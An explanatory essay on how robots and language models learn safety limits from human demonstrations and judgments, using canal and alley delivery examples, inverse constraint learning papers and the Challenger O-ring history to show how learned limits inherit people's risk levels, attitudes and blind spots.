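# Whose risk tolerance is inherited when safety constraints are learned from past behavior

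## How a machine learns safety limits from examples

Many AI systems learn their safety limits from examples of human behavior rather than from rules that engineers write. A self-driving car can learn its following distance from human drivers, and a chatbot can learn which requests to decline from people's judgments of earlier replies. An algorithm has to infer the limit from what people did or approved of, and several different limits usually fit the same examples.

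Suppose a company's operators steer a delivery robot by remote control for a few months while software records every route. The town has a canal, and the robot never travels along the canal's edge in the recordings. When the robot starts planning its own routes, its software has to interpret that absence. The edge may be forbidden, because a robot that slips there ends up in the water. It may be pointless, because no customer lives on the towpath and the path leads nowhere. Or it may be merely unusual, because the operators would have used it but never happened to. The recordings look the same in all three cases, but the right behavior differs. If the edge is forbidden, the robot should keep away even when the towpath would save ten minutes. If it is pointless, the robot should go there if someone on a houseboat there orders groceries. If it is merely unusual, the robot may go, with extra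 care because nobody has tried it.

In BBC News' *Milton Keynes delivery robot takes plunge into canal*, a woman walking her dog says she saw a robot drive straight into the water. The robot belonged to Starship Technologies, whose machines carry ten cameras, ultrasound, radar and GPS. A company spokesman said that Starship knows where each one is to the nearest inch. But a robot's exact position does not determine where it is allowed to go.

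### Why developers learn limits instead of writing them

An engineer could specify the limit for a canal by drawing a line on a map, but most limits are harder to specify. In *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023) give the example of asking a friend to make toast in your kitchen. You would be surprised if the friend broke your plates, even though you never mentioned them. A household robot needs the same limit, but Kim and colleagues say that such limits are difficult to formalize and that users easily forget to specify them because a human helper would understand them anyway.

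Safety limits are hard to formalize in many areas of robotics. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) point out in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* that it is easy to say in English that an off-road vehicle should avoid terrain that would flip it over, but hard to state this precisely as a function. Yang and Sibai (2025) make the same point about tailgating in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*. The limit also often depends on the circumstances. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, describe cars merging on a highway, where a small gap may be enough in slow, dense traffic and good weather, but fast traffic or bad weather calls for a larger one. Ahmed, Akash and Begum (2026) observe in *To Do or Not to Do* that a robot spilling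 liquid creates a serious danger in an older person's home but may matter less in a factory.

People who write a robot's safety limits by hand forget some because there are so many. Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, considered it impractical for a user to program every limit a robot should obey across all its tasks. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, still start from the difficulty of engineering constraints by hand. In March 2026, two delivery robots crashed into a Chicago bus shelter. Afterwards, the engineer Vijay Kumar said in GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from 'edge cases,' scientists say* (2026) that "millions of things" can go wrong and that developers find them very hard to predict.

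*Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its language model Claude to behave, lists several advantages of clear written rules: they are more transparent and predictable, they make violations easier to spot, and they make it harder to manipulate a model into bad behavior. Anthropic also notes that rules often fail to anticipate a situation and can lead to poor outcomes when a model follows them rigidly where they do not serve their purpose. It generally prefers to cultivate judgment, and tries to explain the rules it keeps. Learning from examples could offer some of the same flexibility, but a limit inside a neural network is much harder to inspect, and therefore to challenge, than a written rule.

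### The constrained decision problem

Most of the methods build on one mathematical problem, which has four ingredients. A policy, written π, is a rule, usually a learned one, that maps a situation to an action. A reward function r scores how well the system is doing its task, for instance how quickly the groceries arrive. A cost function c scores how unsafe a state or an action is. The budget, δ, is the total expected cost that the policy may incur. The problem, in the form that Kim and colleagues use, is then:

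maximize J(π, r) subject to J(π, c) ≤ δ

The letter J stands for an expected total over a run:

J(π, f) = E[ f(s₀, a₀) + f(s₁, a₁) + f(s₂, a₂) + … ]

Here s₀ and a₀ are the state and action at the start, s₁ and a₁ are those one step later, and so on until the run ends. E is the average over all the runs the policy might produce, and f is the score to add up, either reward or cost. The goal is to find the policy with the highest average reward among those whose average cost per run stays within the budget. A safety constraint consists of a cost function and its budget.

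The limit applies to the average cost across runs, so a single run can exceed it. Suppose each second on the canal's edge costs 1, a plunge costs 100 in total, and the budget is 1 per run. A robot meets this budget exactly if it spends one second on the edge in every run, or if it keeps well away for ninety-nine runs and falls in on the hundredth. Liu and colleagues call this kind of limit a soft constraint because it allows very costly events if they are rare enough. A hard constraint allows no cost at all, and setting δ to zero produces one if costs are never negative.

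Liu and colleagues use a small example to show why danger should be kept separate from the reward instead of subtracted from it as a penalty. Applied to the canal, suppose the towpath earns a reward of 10 and the road 9, and the operators always take the road. A penalty of 1.5 on the towpath explains their choice, because it lowers the towpath's total to 8.5. A flat prohibition explains it equally well. If roadworks then reduce the road's reward to 8, the robot switches to the towpath under the penalty but stays on the road under the prohibition. The operators' record fits both explanations, so it can't show whether they would have gone near the water for a large enough reward.

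Algorithms that solve the constrained problem also use a penalty, but they adjust it. They maximize r − λc, where λ (lambda) is the penalty per unit of cost, and they raise λ as long as the policy's cost exceeds the fixed budget. In the canal example, with a cost of 1 for taking the towpath and a budget of zero, λ must be at least 1 to keep the robot on the road before the roadworks and at least 2 afterwards.

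All this assumes that someone has already supplied c and δ. Nobody has done so for the plates, the tailgating or the spilled liquid, so developers infer them from recorded behavior or judgments.

### Three families of method

Inverse constraint learning, which Liu and colleagues call inverse constrained reinforcement learning, runs the constrained problem backwards. Demonstrations go in, usually along with the reward for the task, and a safety constraint comes out. A demonstrator is a person or system whose recorded behavior serves as the training data. The algorithm begins with no constraint and finds the policy that earns the most reward, which sends the robot down the towpath whenever that is quicker. It compares this with what the demonstrators did, and puts a cost on the places where the robot went and they did not. Then it finds the best policy under the new cost, compares again, and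 continues until the robot's routes match theirs. (The budget, too, can come from the demonstrators' own record.)

In this procedure, the evidence for a constraint is a benefit that the operators gave up. If the towpath would have saved ten minutes on many trips and they still drove around by the road, they probably had a reason, and the towpath is more likely to be forbidden. If the towpath leads nowhere, they gave up nothing by avoiding it, so their absence from it is uninformative. Even with good data, Kim and colleagues see no clear way to choose between two constraints that differ only in places the demonstrators never visited. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with a single recorded path that any of three different forbidden regions could explain. They suggest preferring the smallest constraint that still accounts for the detour, which is sensible for explaining behavior but less obviously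 so for operating next to deep water.

A learned safety filter is trained on records of safe operation. Another controller proposes each action, and the filter replaces it if it looks unsafe. *Safety with Agency* (2025), on filters for human racing drivers, describes such a filter as a supervisor that monitors a system continuously and steps in only when necessary. The learned filter in *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) leaves an action unchanged if it satisfies the learned constraint. Otherwise the filter searches for the closest action that does, and uses a learned fallback if the search fails. Yang and Sibai build their filter around a barrier function, a score B that is positive inside the safe region and zero at its boundary. The closer B is to zero, the more slowly the filter lets it fall. If B were simply the distance to the canal in meters, one such rule would let the robot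 approach at up to two meters per second from two meters away, half a meter per second from half a meter away, and not at all at the edge.

In practice B is a neural network, and training it requires examples of unsafe states, which designers can't get from safe operation. Yang and Sibai describe earlier filters that treated unusual states as unsafe, either those at the outer edge of the demonstrated region or those that followed from actions a demonstrator would rarely take. Yang and Sibai instead borrow from inverse constraint learning. They compare the demonstrations with a controller that ignores safety, and mark as unsafe the states that the controller enters but the demonstrators avoided. Ahmed and colleagues' filter keeps a robot arm where its camera can see the goal and the view resembles the demonstrations, because the arm's policy is most reliable there. This is useful, but it is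 not the same as keeping people unharmed, although both are called safety.

A refusal model is a language model, or a separate classifier, that learns from judgments whether to answer a request or decline it. The people or models that supply the judgments are called annotators, and they need not demonstrate anything. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) asked annotators to mark an answer as safe only if it posed no risk in any of fourteen categories of harm, and then to rank pairs of answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. They trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model on the harm judgments. Both are necessary because a refusal can count as perfectly safe and still help no one. The problem has the same form as the robot's, with a reply in place of a run. Dai and colleagues wanted every reply to stay below the cost limit, but found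 this hard to guarantee, so they limited the average cost instead. In *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) keep that formulation, call the limit a "safety budget", and apply it while a trained model generates its reply, without retraining it.

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) explains that OpenAI had traditionally trained the models behind ChatGPT either to comply fully or to refuse outright. For GPT-5, the company added a middle option, in which the model gives general guidance but leaves out the dangerous detail. During training, a grader scores each reply from 0 to 1 for safety, judged against a written policy, and from 0 to 1 for helpfulness. The reward is the product of the two scores, so a clear violation gets zero however helpful it is. A borderline reply with a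 safety score of 0.5 and full helpfulness gets the same reward as a fully safe reply with a helpfulness score of 0.5. The scheme has no explicit δ, so how much risk the model may take depends on how the grader scores borderline replies.

In each family, the limit comes from somebody's conduct or judgment. Suppose the robot's operators did use the towpath, and habitually kept half a meter from the water. The robot may well learn half a meter, whether or not that is enough. Can a learned limit be safer than the behavior it came from, and how would anyone know if it were? Comparing the robot with its operators can't answer this, because a robot that had copied all their mistakes would match them perfectly.

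## Risk level, risk attitude and blind spots

A machine that learns its safety limits from people can inherit their risk level, risk attitude and blind spots. A risk level is how often someone actually runs into a hazard or causes harm, counted per trip, per mile or per reply. A risk attitude is how a person weighs a possible harm against a benefit, given what they believe the odds to be. A blind spot is a danger missing from the data because the people who supplied the data overlooked it or never encountered it. Risk tolerance is the risk a person knowingly accepts. Someone who underestimates a danger can therefore have a low risk tolerance and a high risk level.

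### One record, three explanations

Suppose the delivery company's workers push carts from a warehouse to the street. The long route is safe. The shortcut runs down an alley where people step out of back doors, and a cart injures someone on one in 10,000 trips through it. The workers take the alley whenever it saves more than two minutes, which is on 10% of their trips, so their risk level is one injury per 100,000 trips. The company records the trips and trains a robot on them.

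Suppose also that the workers choose by simple arithmetic. They multiply the odds of an injury, as they believe them to be, by the number of minutes they would give up to prevent one injury. If the alley saves more than the result, they take it. At least three kinds of worker then leave the same record:

| Workers who | Odds they believe | Minutes they would give up to prevent one injury | They take the alley to save more than |
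|---|---|---|---|
| accept the risk | 1 in 10,000 | 20,000 | 2 minutes |
| underestimate the risk | 1 in 100,000 | 200,000 | 2 minutes |
| are under pressure | 1 in 10,000 | 200,000 | 2 minutes (20 if they were free to choose) |

Workers who accept the risk have made a choice, and a robot that copies them repeats it. Whether they were entitled to make that choice for the people behind the doors is a separate question. Workers who underestimate the risk think they are accepting one injury per million trips, but they cause ten. To serve what these workers care about, the robot should combine their 200,000 minutes with the true odds. It would then enter the alley only to save more than 20 minutes, which in practice means never. Workers under pressure would also avoid the alley if they could, but their supervisor dismisses anyone who arrives more than two minutes late. A robot has no job to lose,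 so it should go the long way, and the company should review its schedule.

An algorithm that sets its budget δ to match the workers' record will arrive at one injury per 100,000 trips in all three cases. At that rate, a warehouse with 20,000 trips a year would have one injury every five years, and a fleet of robots making a million trips a year would injure ten people annually.

A robot may also face a danger in the alley that the workers never did. People behind the doors can hear a worker's footsteps and wait, but an electric robot is nearly silent. No recording of the workers contains this hazard, whatever they believed about the risks and however much they cared about them.

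### Separating what people want from how they err

It is natural to hope that a better algorithm with more recordings could work out which explanation is right. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that behavior alone can never settle it. They split a person into two parts. The reward function R is what the person wants. The planner p is everything that turns wants into actions, including the person's skill, false beliefs and biases. Together they produce the person's policy π:

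p(R) = π

To make the task as easy as possible, Armstrong and Mindermann then assume that the algorithm is given π in full, so it can predict what the person will do in every situation. It only has to split π into p and R. But any reward function R fits, because one can always define a planner p that produces π whatever the reward. More observation can't help, because π already includes everything the person would do.

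Scientists usually deal with such ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object. They show that some absurd, or "degenerate", explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be:

- The worker wants nothing at all (R is zero everywhere), and the planner produces her usual behavior regardless.
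- The worker's only wish is to do exactly what she does, and she is perfect at it. R is 1 for the action she takes in each situation and 0 for every other.
- The worker hates doing exactly what she does, and always picks the action she likes least.

Any correct explanation must contain enough information to generate the worker's behavior. The degenerate explanations add only a few lines of code to that, so no other explanation can be much shorter. Every sensible explanation also has a mirror image of nearly the same length, in which the signs of both the wants and the planner are reversed. In the alley example, the mirror image is a group of workers who want to injure people but plan so badly that they stay away nine times out of ten.

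The sensible explanation, by contrast, has to specify how people err and by how much. Armstrong and Mindermann mention an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods. A full account would have to explain why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that any reasonable split between wants and errors is more complex than the degenerate ones, so choosing the simplest split would give the wrong answer.

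This conjecture is the weakest part of the argument. Similar reasoning seems to rule out physics. A theory in which the universe began with nothing and the laws of nature are a list of everything that happened next also fits every observation ever made, yet physicists do well by looking for simple laws. An explanation can also be very complex and still be the shortest one available. A complete list of what a person would do in every conceivable situation is enormous, and the most compact way to generate it may well be to describe what the person wants and how they go wrong. The degenerate explanations would then be slightly longer than the sensible one.

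This objection doesn't rule out the mirror image, because it differs from the sensible explanation only by a pair of minus signs. An engineer can exclude it, along with the three degenerate cases, but the recordings give no grounds for doing so. All the explanations predict the same trips, so the choice among them doesn't matter for predicting what the workers do now, but it does matter for predicting what they would do if they knew the true odds.

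Armstrong and Mindermann call what is missing "normative assumptions", beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. They think humans share many of these, which would explain why people often agree when they judge each other's motives. The most common assumption in the field is noisy rationality, under which a person chooses an action with probability proportional to the exponential of its value. Good actions are then likely, bad ones are rare, and mistakes are random. This lets researchers infer what a person wants, but a mistake that the person makes every day looks like a preference. Other researchers assume a particular bias, such as short-sighted planning, and estimate its strength together with the person's wants.

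In the alley, modest assumptions would be enough to find out why the workers take shortcuts. The company could put up a sign with the true odds of injury. If the workers had underestimated them, the shortcuts would nearly stop. If the shortcuts continued, the company could drop the rule about lateness and see whether that stopped them. The test assumes that the workers believe the sign and that they care about injuries as much as before. Both assumptions are plausible, but they don't come from the original recordings.

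People disagree about what counts as a mistake in decisions involving risk. Armstrong and Mindermann cite Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky's study of the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between gambles in which many people violate the standard theory of rational choice. Participants disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds when they heard an argument for the other side. Designers who build an algorithm to "correct" a demonstrator's fear of rare disasters are therefore adopting one of these disputed views of rationality.

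### Inferring a risk attitude from choices

Inverse reinforcement learning, an older method related to inverse constraint learning, infers a person's reward or cost function from their behavior. The usual version assumes that people care only about average cost. Risk-sensitive versions allow for people who give bad outcomes more weight than their frequency alone would justify.

A common way to express this is conditional value at risk, or CVaR. It is the average cost over the worst fraction α of outcomes. For a cost Z that varies continuously, the formula is

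CVaR_α(Z) = E[ Z | Z ≥ v ]

where v is the cost that only a fraction α of outcomes exceed. Suppose the long way round always costs three minutes. Out of a hundred trips by another shortcut, 95 cost nothing, four cost 10 minutes because something blocks the path, and one costs 100 because the cart tips over. The average is 1.4 minutes, so a worker who cares only about averages takes the shortcut. The worst five trips cost 140 minutes between them, so CVaR at α = 0.05 is 28 minutes, and a worker who judges by that figure goes the long way. At α = 1, CVaR is just the ordinary average.

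Inferring α means running this calculation backwards. A worker who takes the long way must be judging the shortcut by its worst 46 trips in a hundred or fewer, because over the worst 47 it averages less than three minutes. One choice gives only a loose bound on α, but choices between many different routes tighten it.

A worker who cares only about averages could also arrive at 28 minutes by wrongly believing that the shortcut ends in a blocked path four times out of five and in a tipped cart the rest of the time. The average would then be 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 100 = 28. A cautious worker who knows the true odds would therefore make the same choice as a risk-neutral worker who believes exaggerated ones.

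This equivalence holds for the whole family of "coherent" risk measures to which CVaR belongs, and Singh, Lacotte and colleagues (2017), in *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods*, build their method on it. They model a person as someone who considers a range of possible odds and judges each action by the worst of them:

ρ(Z) = max over q in P of E_q[Z]

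Here q is one set of odds, E_q is the average cost under those odds, and P is the whole range, which the algorithm infers from behavior. One reason for using a range is Daniel Ellsberg's urn experiment. People would rather bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than on one with an unknown mixture, whether red or black wins. No single set of odds for the unknown urn can explain both preferences.

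Singh and colleagues tested the method on ten people in a driving simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. Participants had to follow a car as closely as they could without hitting it. Every 1.5 seconds the car made one of four maneuvers at random. Participants knew the maneuvers but not the odds. After each participant practiced for a minute, the algorithm learned from one minute of their driving and then predicted the next. For all ten people, it predicted the distance between the cars more accurately than a model based on average cost, with errors between 2.6% and 22% lower.

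The largest improvement came from a cautious driver who stayed about six car lengths back. The algorithm inferred that this driver put the chance of braking between 0.5 and 0.85, although the true figure was 0.3. The driver may have believed that, or may have had a fair idea of the odds and hated the thought of a crash. A car that copied the six-car-length distance would be equally cautious in either case, but telling the driver the true odds might lead them to follow more closely only in the first case. For another participant, the algorithm inferred a belief that braking, the maneuver most likely to cause a collision, was very unlikely. If the participant really believed this, it is a blind spot that the method treats as risk attitude.

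The method also depends on several assumptions. Singh and colleagues chose the variables in the cost function by hand, such as distance and relative speed, and fixed how far ahead people plan. They also assumed that the other car does not react to the participant. Their proof that the method eventually matches a person's actions covers only single decisions with a known cost function of a mathematically convenient shape. Even in those cases, it does not guarantee that the method identifies the person's reasons for acting. People may also drive differently on a road, because a crash in the simulator could not hurt anyone.

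Ratliff and Mazumdar (2017), in *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, start instead from prospect theory, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point. Their value function is

v(y) = k₊(y − y₀)^ζ₊ for gains, and v(y) = −k₋(y₀ − y)^ζ₋ for losses

where y is the outcome and y₀ the reference point. If k₋ is larger than k₊, losses weigh more than equal gains. If both exponents are below 1, the person is cautious about gains but willing to gamble to avoid a loss. Ratliff and Mazumdar tried to recover these numbers from simulated agents crossing a grid of rewards and penalties.

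They also checked what happens when the algorithm assumes the wrong kind of value function, since any model of a real person will be wrong to some degree. They took 10,000 runs by an agent that was cautious about gains and gambled on losses, and fitted an exponential function, which can't represent that combination. The average gap between the agent's policy and the learned one was 0.054 on a scale from 0 (identical behavior) to 1, compared with 0.015 for the right kind of function. But the wrong model still reproduced the agent's most likely path. This is reassuring for predicting behavior, but it means that a matching path is weak evidence of the risk attitude behind it.

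### What the records leave out

The examples so far assumed complete recordings, but the most informative runs are the ones most likely to be missing. Suppose 100 workers each go down the alley 1,000 times, with a 1 in 10,000 chance of injuring someone on each passage. About ten of them will injure someone. If the company dismisses those ten and deletes their recordings as failed demonstrations, it keeps 90,000 passages without a single injury. A statistician's rule of thumb is that after n trials without an accident, one can be 95% confident that the accident rate is below 3/n. The company would therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 30,000, when the true rate is three times that.

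The workers won't learn the true odds from their own experience either. At 2,000 passages a year, the chance of a year without injuries is 82% at the true odds and 98% at the odds the optimistic workers believe in. Most of them will see several years in a row without injuries and take this as evidence that they are right. Recording more workers doesn't help if they all share the belief.

Near misses disappear from the log in a different way. If someone steps out of a door and the worker swerves and stops the cart just short of them, the delivery still arrives on time, and the log entry is the same as for an empty alley. An algorithm that treats everywhere the workers went as permitted will count the near miss as more evidence that the alley is acceptable.

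Even leaving out the successes can hide a danger. In January 1986 the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart after launch, killing its crew of seven, because rubber O-rings failed to seal a joint in one of its booster rockets. The night before, managers had discussed whether cold weather made O-ring damage more likely. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, they compared only the flights that had suffered damage, which showed no pattern between 53 and 75 degrees Fahrenheit. Including the undamaged flights would have shown them that all four flights at 63 degrees or below had damage, compared with three cases in twenty flights at 66 degrees or above.

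### How a danger becomes normal

O-ring damage had a long history by then. The designers had expected hot gas never to touch the rings, but on the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, it burned 0.053 inches into one of them. The Presidential Commission found that as damage kept appearing, NASA and its contractor Morton Thiokol raised the amount they considered acceptable. At one stage, NASA's flight reviews compared a predicted worst case of 0.090 inches with a limit of 0.095, a margin of about 5%. After later tests, the limit rose to 0.125 inches.

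The sociologist Diane Vaughan, in *System Effects*, calls this process the normalization of deviance. Engineers repeatedly reinterpreted a departure from the design as normal, until flying with it no longer seemed like a departure. Some warnings lost their force because they were mixed. A flight with damage was often followed by one with little or none, which convinced engineers that they had fixed the problem. Other warnings seemed like freak events that would not recur. Eventually damage became so common that it looked like a sign of the machine working as predicted. Pressure to keep to the launch schedule also contributed, and the officials responsible for oversight depended on the project teams for information. Vaughan finds the same pattern in the loss of the shuttle *Columbia* in 2003. Foam had broken off and struck the vehicle for years, and days after the accident the program manager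 held up a piece of foam and said, "We were comfortable with it."

A robot trained on recordings of a workplace like this would learn whatever had become normal by the time the recording started. If the workers once slowed down at every door but gradually stopped doing so because nothing happened, recordings made afterward would not show their earlier caution.

People still disagree about what the managers were thinking. In an appendix to the report of the Presidential Commission, the physicist Richard Feynman compared their reliance on past flights to Russian roulette, where surviving the first shot is little comfort for the next. His point about evidence holds whatever the managers believed. But Vaughan rejects the idea that they were knowingly gambling. In a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, she writes that engineering analysis and successful missions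 had convinced them it was safe to fly, which would make their failure a blind spot rather than a reckless attitude.

In *Review of The Challenger Launch Decision*, Meiksins (1997) finds most of Vaughan's case persuasive but thinks it goes too far. She often cites the fact that people followed the rules as evidence that nobody did wrong, which he says "tends to assume what needs to be proven". He adds that she had little access to events at Thiokol, where engineers recommended against the launch and managers then shut them out of the decision. There may have been more worry behind the earlier launches than her account allows. Those launches have the same possible explanations as the behavior of the workers in the alley: knowing acceptance, mistaken belief, or pressure. A robot trained on the workers' trips would have only the trips to go on, without the kind of memos and sworn testimony that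 Vaughan and Meiksins had.

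## How inverse constraint learning sets its limit

The warehouse workers' recordings aren't enough to determine why they took the alley, so an inverse constraint learning algorithm infers a limit by making assumptions about the workers, usually that they were safe and good at the job. Where those assumptions fail, the robot can end up with the workers' level of risk, or a much higher one.

### Forbidding what the demonstrators passed up

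Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, described a method that many later algorithms build on. It needs to know the reward for the task, and it needs a guess at how people would behave if nothing were forbidden. The guess is noisy rationality again, applied to whole runs. The probability of a run ξ is then

P(ξ) = e^R(ξ) / Z(C) if C allows the run, and 0 if it doesn't

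Here C is the set of forbidden states and actions, and R(ξ) is the total reward of the run. Z(C) is the sum of e^R over every run that C allows, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. The algorithm looks for the C that makes the recorded runs most probable. Forbidding a run removes its term from Z(C), which makes all the remaining runs more likely, and the effect is largest when the forbidden run had a high reward. In practice, the algorithm therefore searches for the highest-reward behavior that never appears in the recordings.

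Suppose a robot can take a risky shortcut with a reward of 10 or a safe road with a reward of 6. With nothing forbidden, the formula predicts the shortcut on 98% of runs. If the operators take the road in all 100 recorded runs, forbidding the shortcut makes each of those runs about 56 times as likely, so the algorithm forbids it.

If one operator takes the shortcut in just one of the 100 runs, that run has probability zero under a C that forbids the shortcut. The probability of the whole record is the product of the probabilities of the runs, so it is also zero. If C allows the shortcut, the record has a probability of about 10⁻¹⁷³, which is tiny but more than zero, so the algorithm does not forbid the shortcut. A robot that then plans for reward will take the shortcut every time, although the operators took it only once in 100 runs.

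A hard constraint learned this way therefore cannot forbid anything a demonstrator did. Scobee and Sastry acknowledge that their method can learn a constraint only if every demonstration respects it, and they hoped later work would relax this requirement. Until then, someone has to remove the violations from the data beforehand, and they can remove only the ones they recognize.

The method can also forbid too much. If C may be any set, the best fit always comes from forbidding everything the demonstrators didn't do. Scobee and Sastry avoid this by adding one small prohibition at a time, always the one that rules out the most probable runs missing from the demonstrations, and stopping when the next would improve the fit only slightly. This worked well on a simulated grid, but the algorithm missed a real ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. The goal lay to the right, so hardly anyone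 would have moved that way even without the ban, and the omission does harm only if the goal is moved.

Scobee and Sastry also tried the method on recordings of 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor. The algorithm correctly inferred that something was in the middle, but it marked only some of the squares the obstacle covered, along with three the obstacle didn't cover. Nearly everyone walks around an object safely and efficiently, so the method's assumptions were easy to meet.

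### The riskiest move sets the threshold

Many dangers are matters of probability. A robot near a canal can skid, and no operator can reduce the chance to zero. McPherson, Stocking and Sastry (2021), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations*, extended the method to such cases. Instead of forbidding a dangerous state x outright, they limit the chance of entering it on any one step:

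P(next state is x | current state and action) ≤ ψ(x)

The algorithm sets ψ(x) as low as it can without ruling out any demonstration or leaving the robot in a state with no permitted move. In effect, the riskiest move that anyone made toward x sets the threshold. Suppose nine operators always stay far enough from the canal that a skid has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending in the water, but a tenth once cuts a corner where the chance is 1 in 20. The threshold becomes 1 in 20 for every robot on every step. Recording more operators can raise the threshold but cannot lower it.

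ψ measures the risk the experts took, whether or not they knew the odds, so it is closer to a risk level than to a risk tolerance, which is what McPherson and colleagues call it. Their experiment doesn't show how well the algorithm measures ψ, because they fixed it at 0.25 for both the true constraints and the candidates. The algorithm, tested on 100 simulated demonstrations, only had to find where the constraints were. They note that human experts may misjudge odds systematically, and they suggest that future algorithms should allow for this.

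### A game between a policy and a constraint

Kim and colleagues work with averages, so a single bad run no longer decides the matter. They set up a game between two players. The policy player tries to earn reward within the current constraint. The constraint player tries to find a cost function that makes the policy look as bad as possible next to the demonstrators. Suppose the demonstrators take the risky shortcut in 10% of their runs and so earn 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4 on average. In its simplest form, the game then goes like this:

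1. Nothing has a cost yet, so the policy takes the shortcut every time and earns 10.
2. The constraint player compares the policy's 100% with the demonstrators' 10%. Putting a cost of 1 on the shortcut separates them best.
3. The algorithm works out what the demonstrators would have paid under this cost function, which is 0.1 per run on average, and makes that the budget. In symbols, δ = J(π_E, c), where π_E is the demonstrators' policy.
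4. The policy player looks for the most rewarding policy within the budget. It takes the shortcut in 10% of runs and the road in the rest, and earns 6.4.
5. The constraint player can no longer find a difference between the policy and the demonstrators, and the game is over.

Real problems take many more rounds. In each, the constraint player must choose a cost function that does well against all the earlier policies together. The algorithm then keeps the constraint that does best on data not used in training.

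Kim and colleagues prove that at least one of the constraints found along the way leads to a policy π with two properties:

J(π, c\*) ≤ J(π_E, c\*) + ε̄T and J(π, r) ≥ J(π_E, r)

Here c\* is the true cost function, T is the number of steps in a run, and ε̄ is an average error that shrinks as the game goes on. In words, the learner is about as safe as the demonstrators, or safer, and earns at least as much.

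The reward guarantee follows from the choice of budget. The budget is set to the amount the demonstrators' policy uses, so their policy always fits within it, and the best policy that fits can't earn less than they did. The safety guarantee depends on the constraint player. If the learned policies were clearly less safe than the demonstrators by the true measure, c\*, the constraint player could have chosen c\* and done better in the game. This works only if c\* is among the functions the constraint player may choose. If those functions depend only on position and speed, and the real danger is that people can't hear an electric motor, the guarantee doesn't cover that danger.

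Kim and colleagues note that the theorem doesn't require the demonstrators to be good at the task. When they added random noise to the demonstrators' actions, the learner earned more reward than the demonstrators and was just as safe, although it did not recover the exact constraint. Kim and colleagues describe the demonstrators as safe, but the proof doesn't use this assumption. It only compares the learner with the demonstrators, so if the demonstrators injure one person in every 100,000 trips, a learner that injures people at the same rate satisfies the theorem.

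### Why the learner spends the whole budget

The inequality allows the learner to be safer than the demonstrators, but the policy player gets no reward for the extra safety. Wherever more risk increases reward, the policy takes as much risk as the budget permits.

This is still true if the learner is more skillful than the people it learned from. Suppose the shortcut's reward is 28 on the one day in ten when an urgent order is waiting at the far end, and 8 on other days, so the average is still 10. The danger is the same every day, and the cost function depends only on the route. Demonstrators who can't tell the days apart take the shortcut on a random 10% of them and get an average reward of 6.4. A learner that can tell them apart takes the shortcut only when there is an urgent order, so it runs the same risk and averages 8.2. It could have matched the demonstrators' average reward while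 taking the shortcut on fewer than 2% of days, but the algorithm uses all of the extra skill to increase reward.

Greater safety might not reduce the reward much. In the original example, where the shortcut always gives a reward of 10, lowering the budget from 0.1 to 0.01 means the learner takes the shortcut in 1% of runs and earns 6.04 on average. The risk falls by 90% and the reward by less than 6%. But the learner can't infer a budget of 0.01 from the recordings, so a person would have to choose it.

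The budget of 0.1 may not describe anyone's behavior. It could come from ten operators who each take the shortcut in one run out of ten, or from one who always takes it and nine who never do. The average is the same in both cases, so the algorithm trains the same robot. In the second case, nine operators would think the robot reckless and the tenth would think it timid. Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026) point out in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* that existing methods typically assume a single expert or several with identical objectives. Their own method tries to tell different demonstrators apart.

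### What a budget of zero means

Setting the budget to the demonstrators' own cost works only for tasks they demonstrated, because a new task has no demonstrations to measure that cost from. Kim and colleagues therefore have a second version of the game for several tasks, such as making toast and washing dishes in the same kitchen. All the tasks share one constraint, and the budget is zero.

This is less strict than it sounds, because the constraint player may now use only cost functions that the demonstrators already satisfy, meaning that their average cost on each task is zero or less. The effect on the shortcut depends on whether costs can be negative.

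If constraint functions can't take negative values, any function that penalizes the shortcut gives the demonstrators an average above zero, because they took it in 10% of runs. The constraint player has to discard every such function. The remaining functions don't penalize the shortcut, so the robot takes it every time. The maximum-likelihood method fails in the same way, for the same reason.

Kim and colleagues allow negative costs, between −1 and 1. The constraint player can put a cost of 0.9 on the shortcut and −0.1 on the road. The demonstrators' average is then 0.1 × 0.9 − 0.9 × 0.1 = 0, so the function is admissible. Because the choice of costs determines where zero falls, a robot with a budget of zero may still take the shortcut in exactly 10% of runs.

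The guarantee for new tasks is weaker as well. It holds only on average across tasks, so the robot could be less safe than the demonstrators at some of them. Kim and colleagues also have to assume that the demonstrators satisfy the true constraint on average, which the theorem for a single task didn't require.

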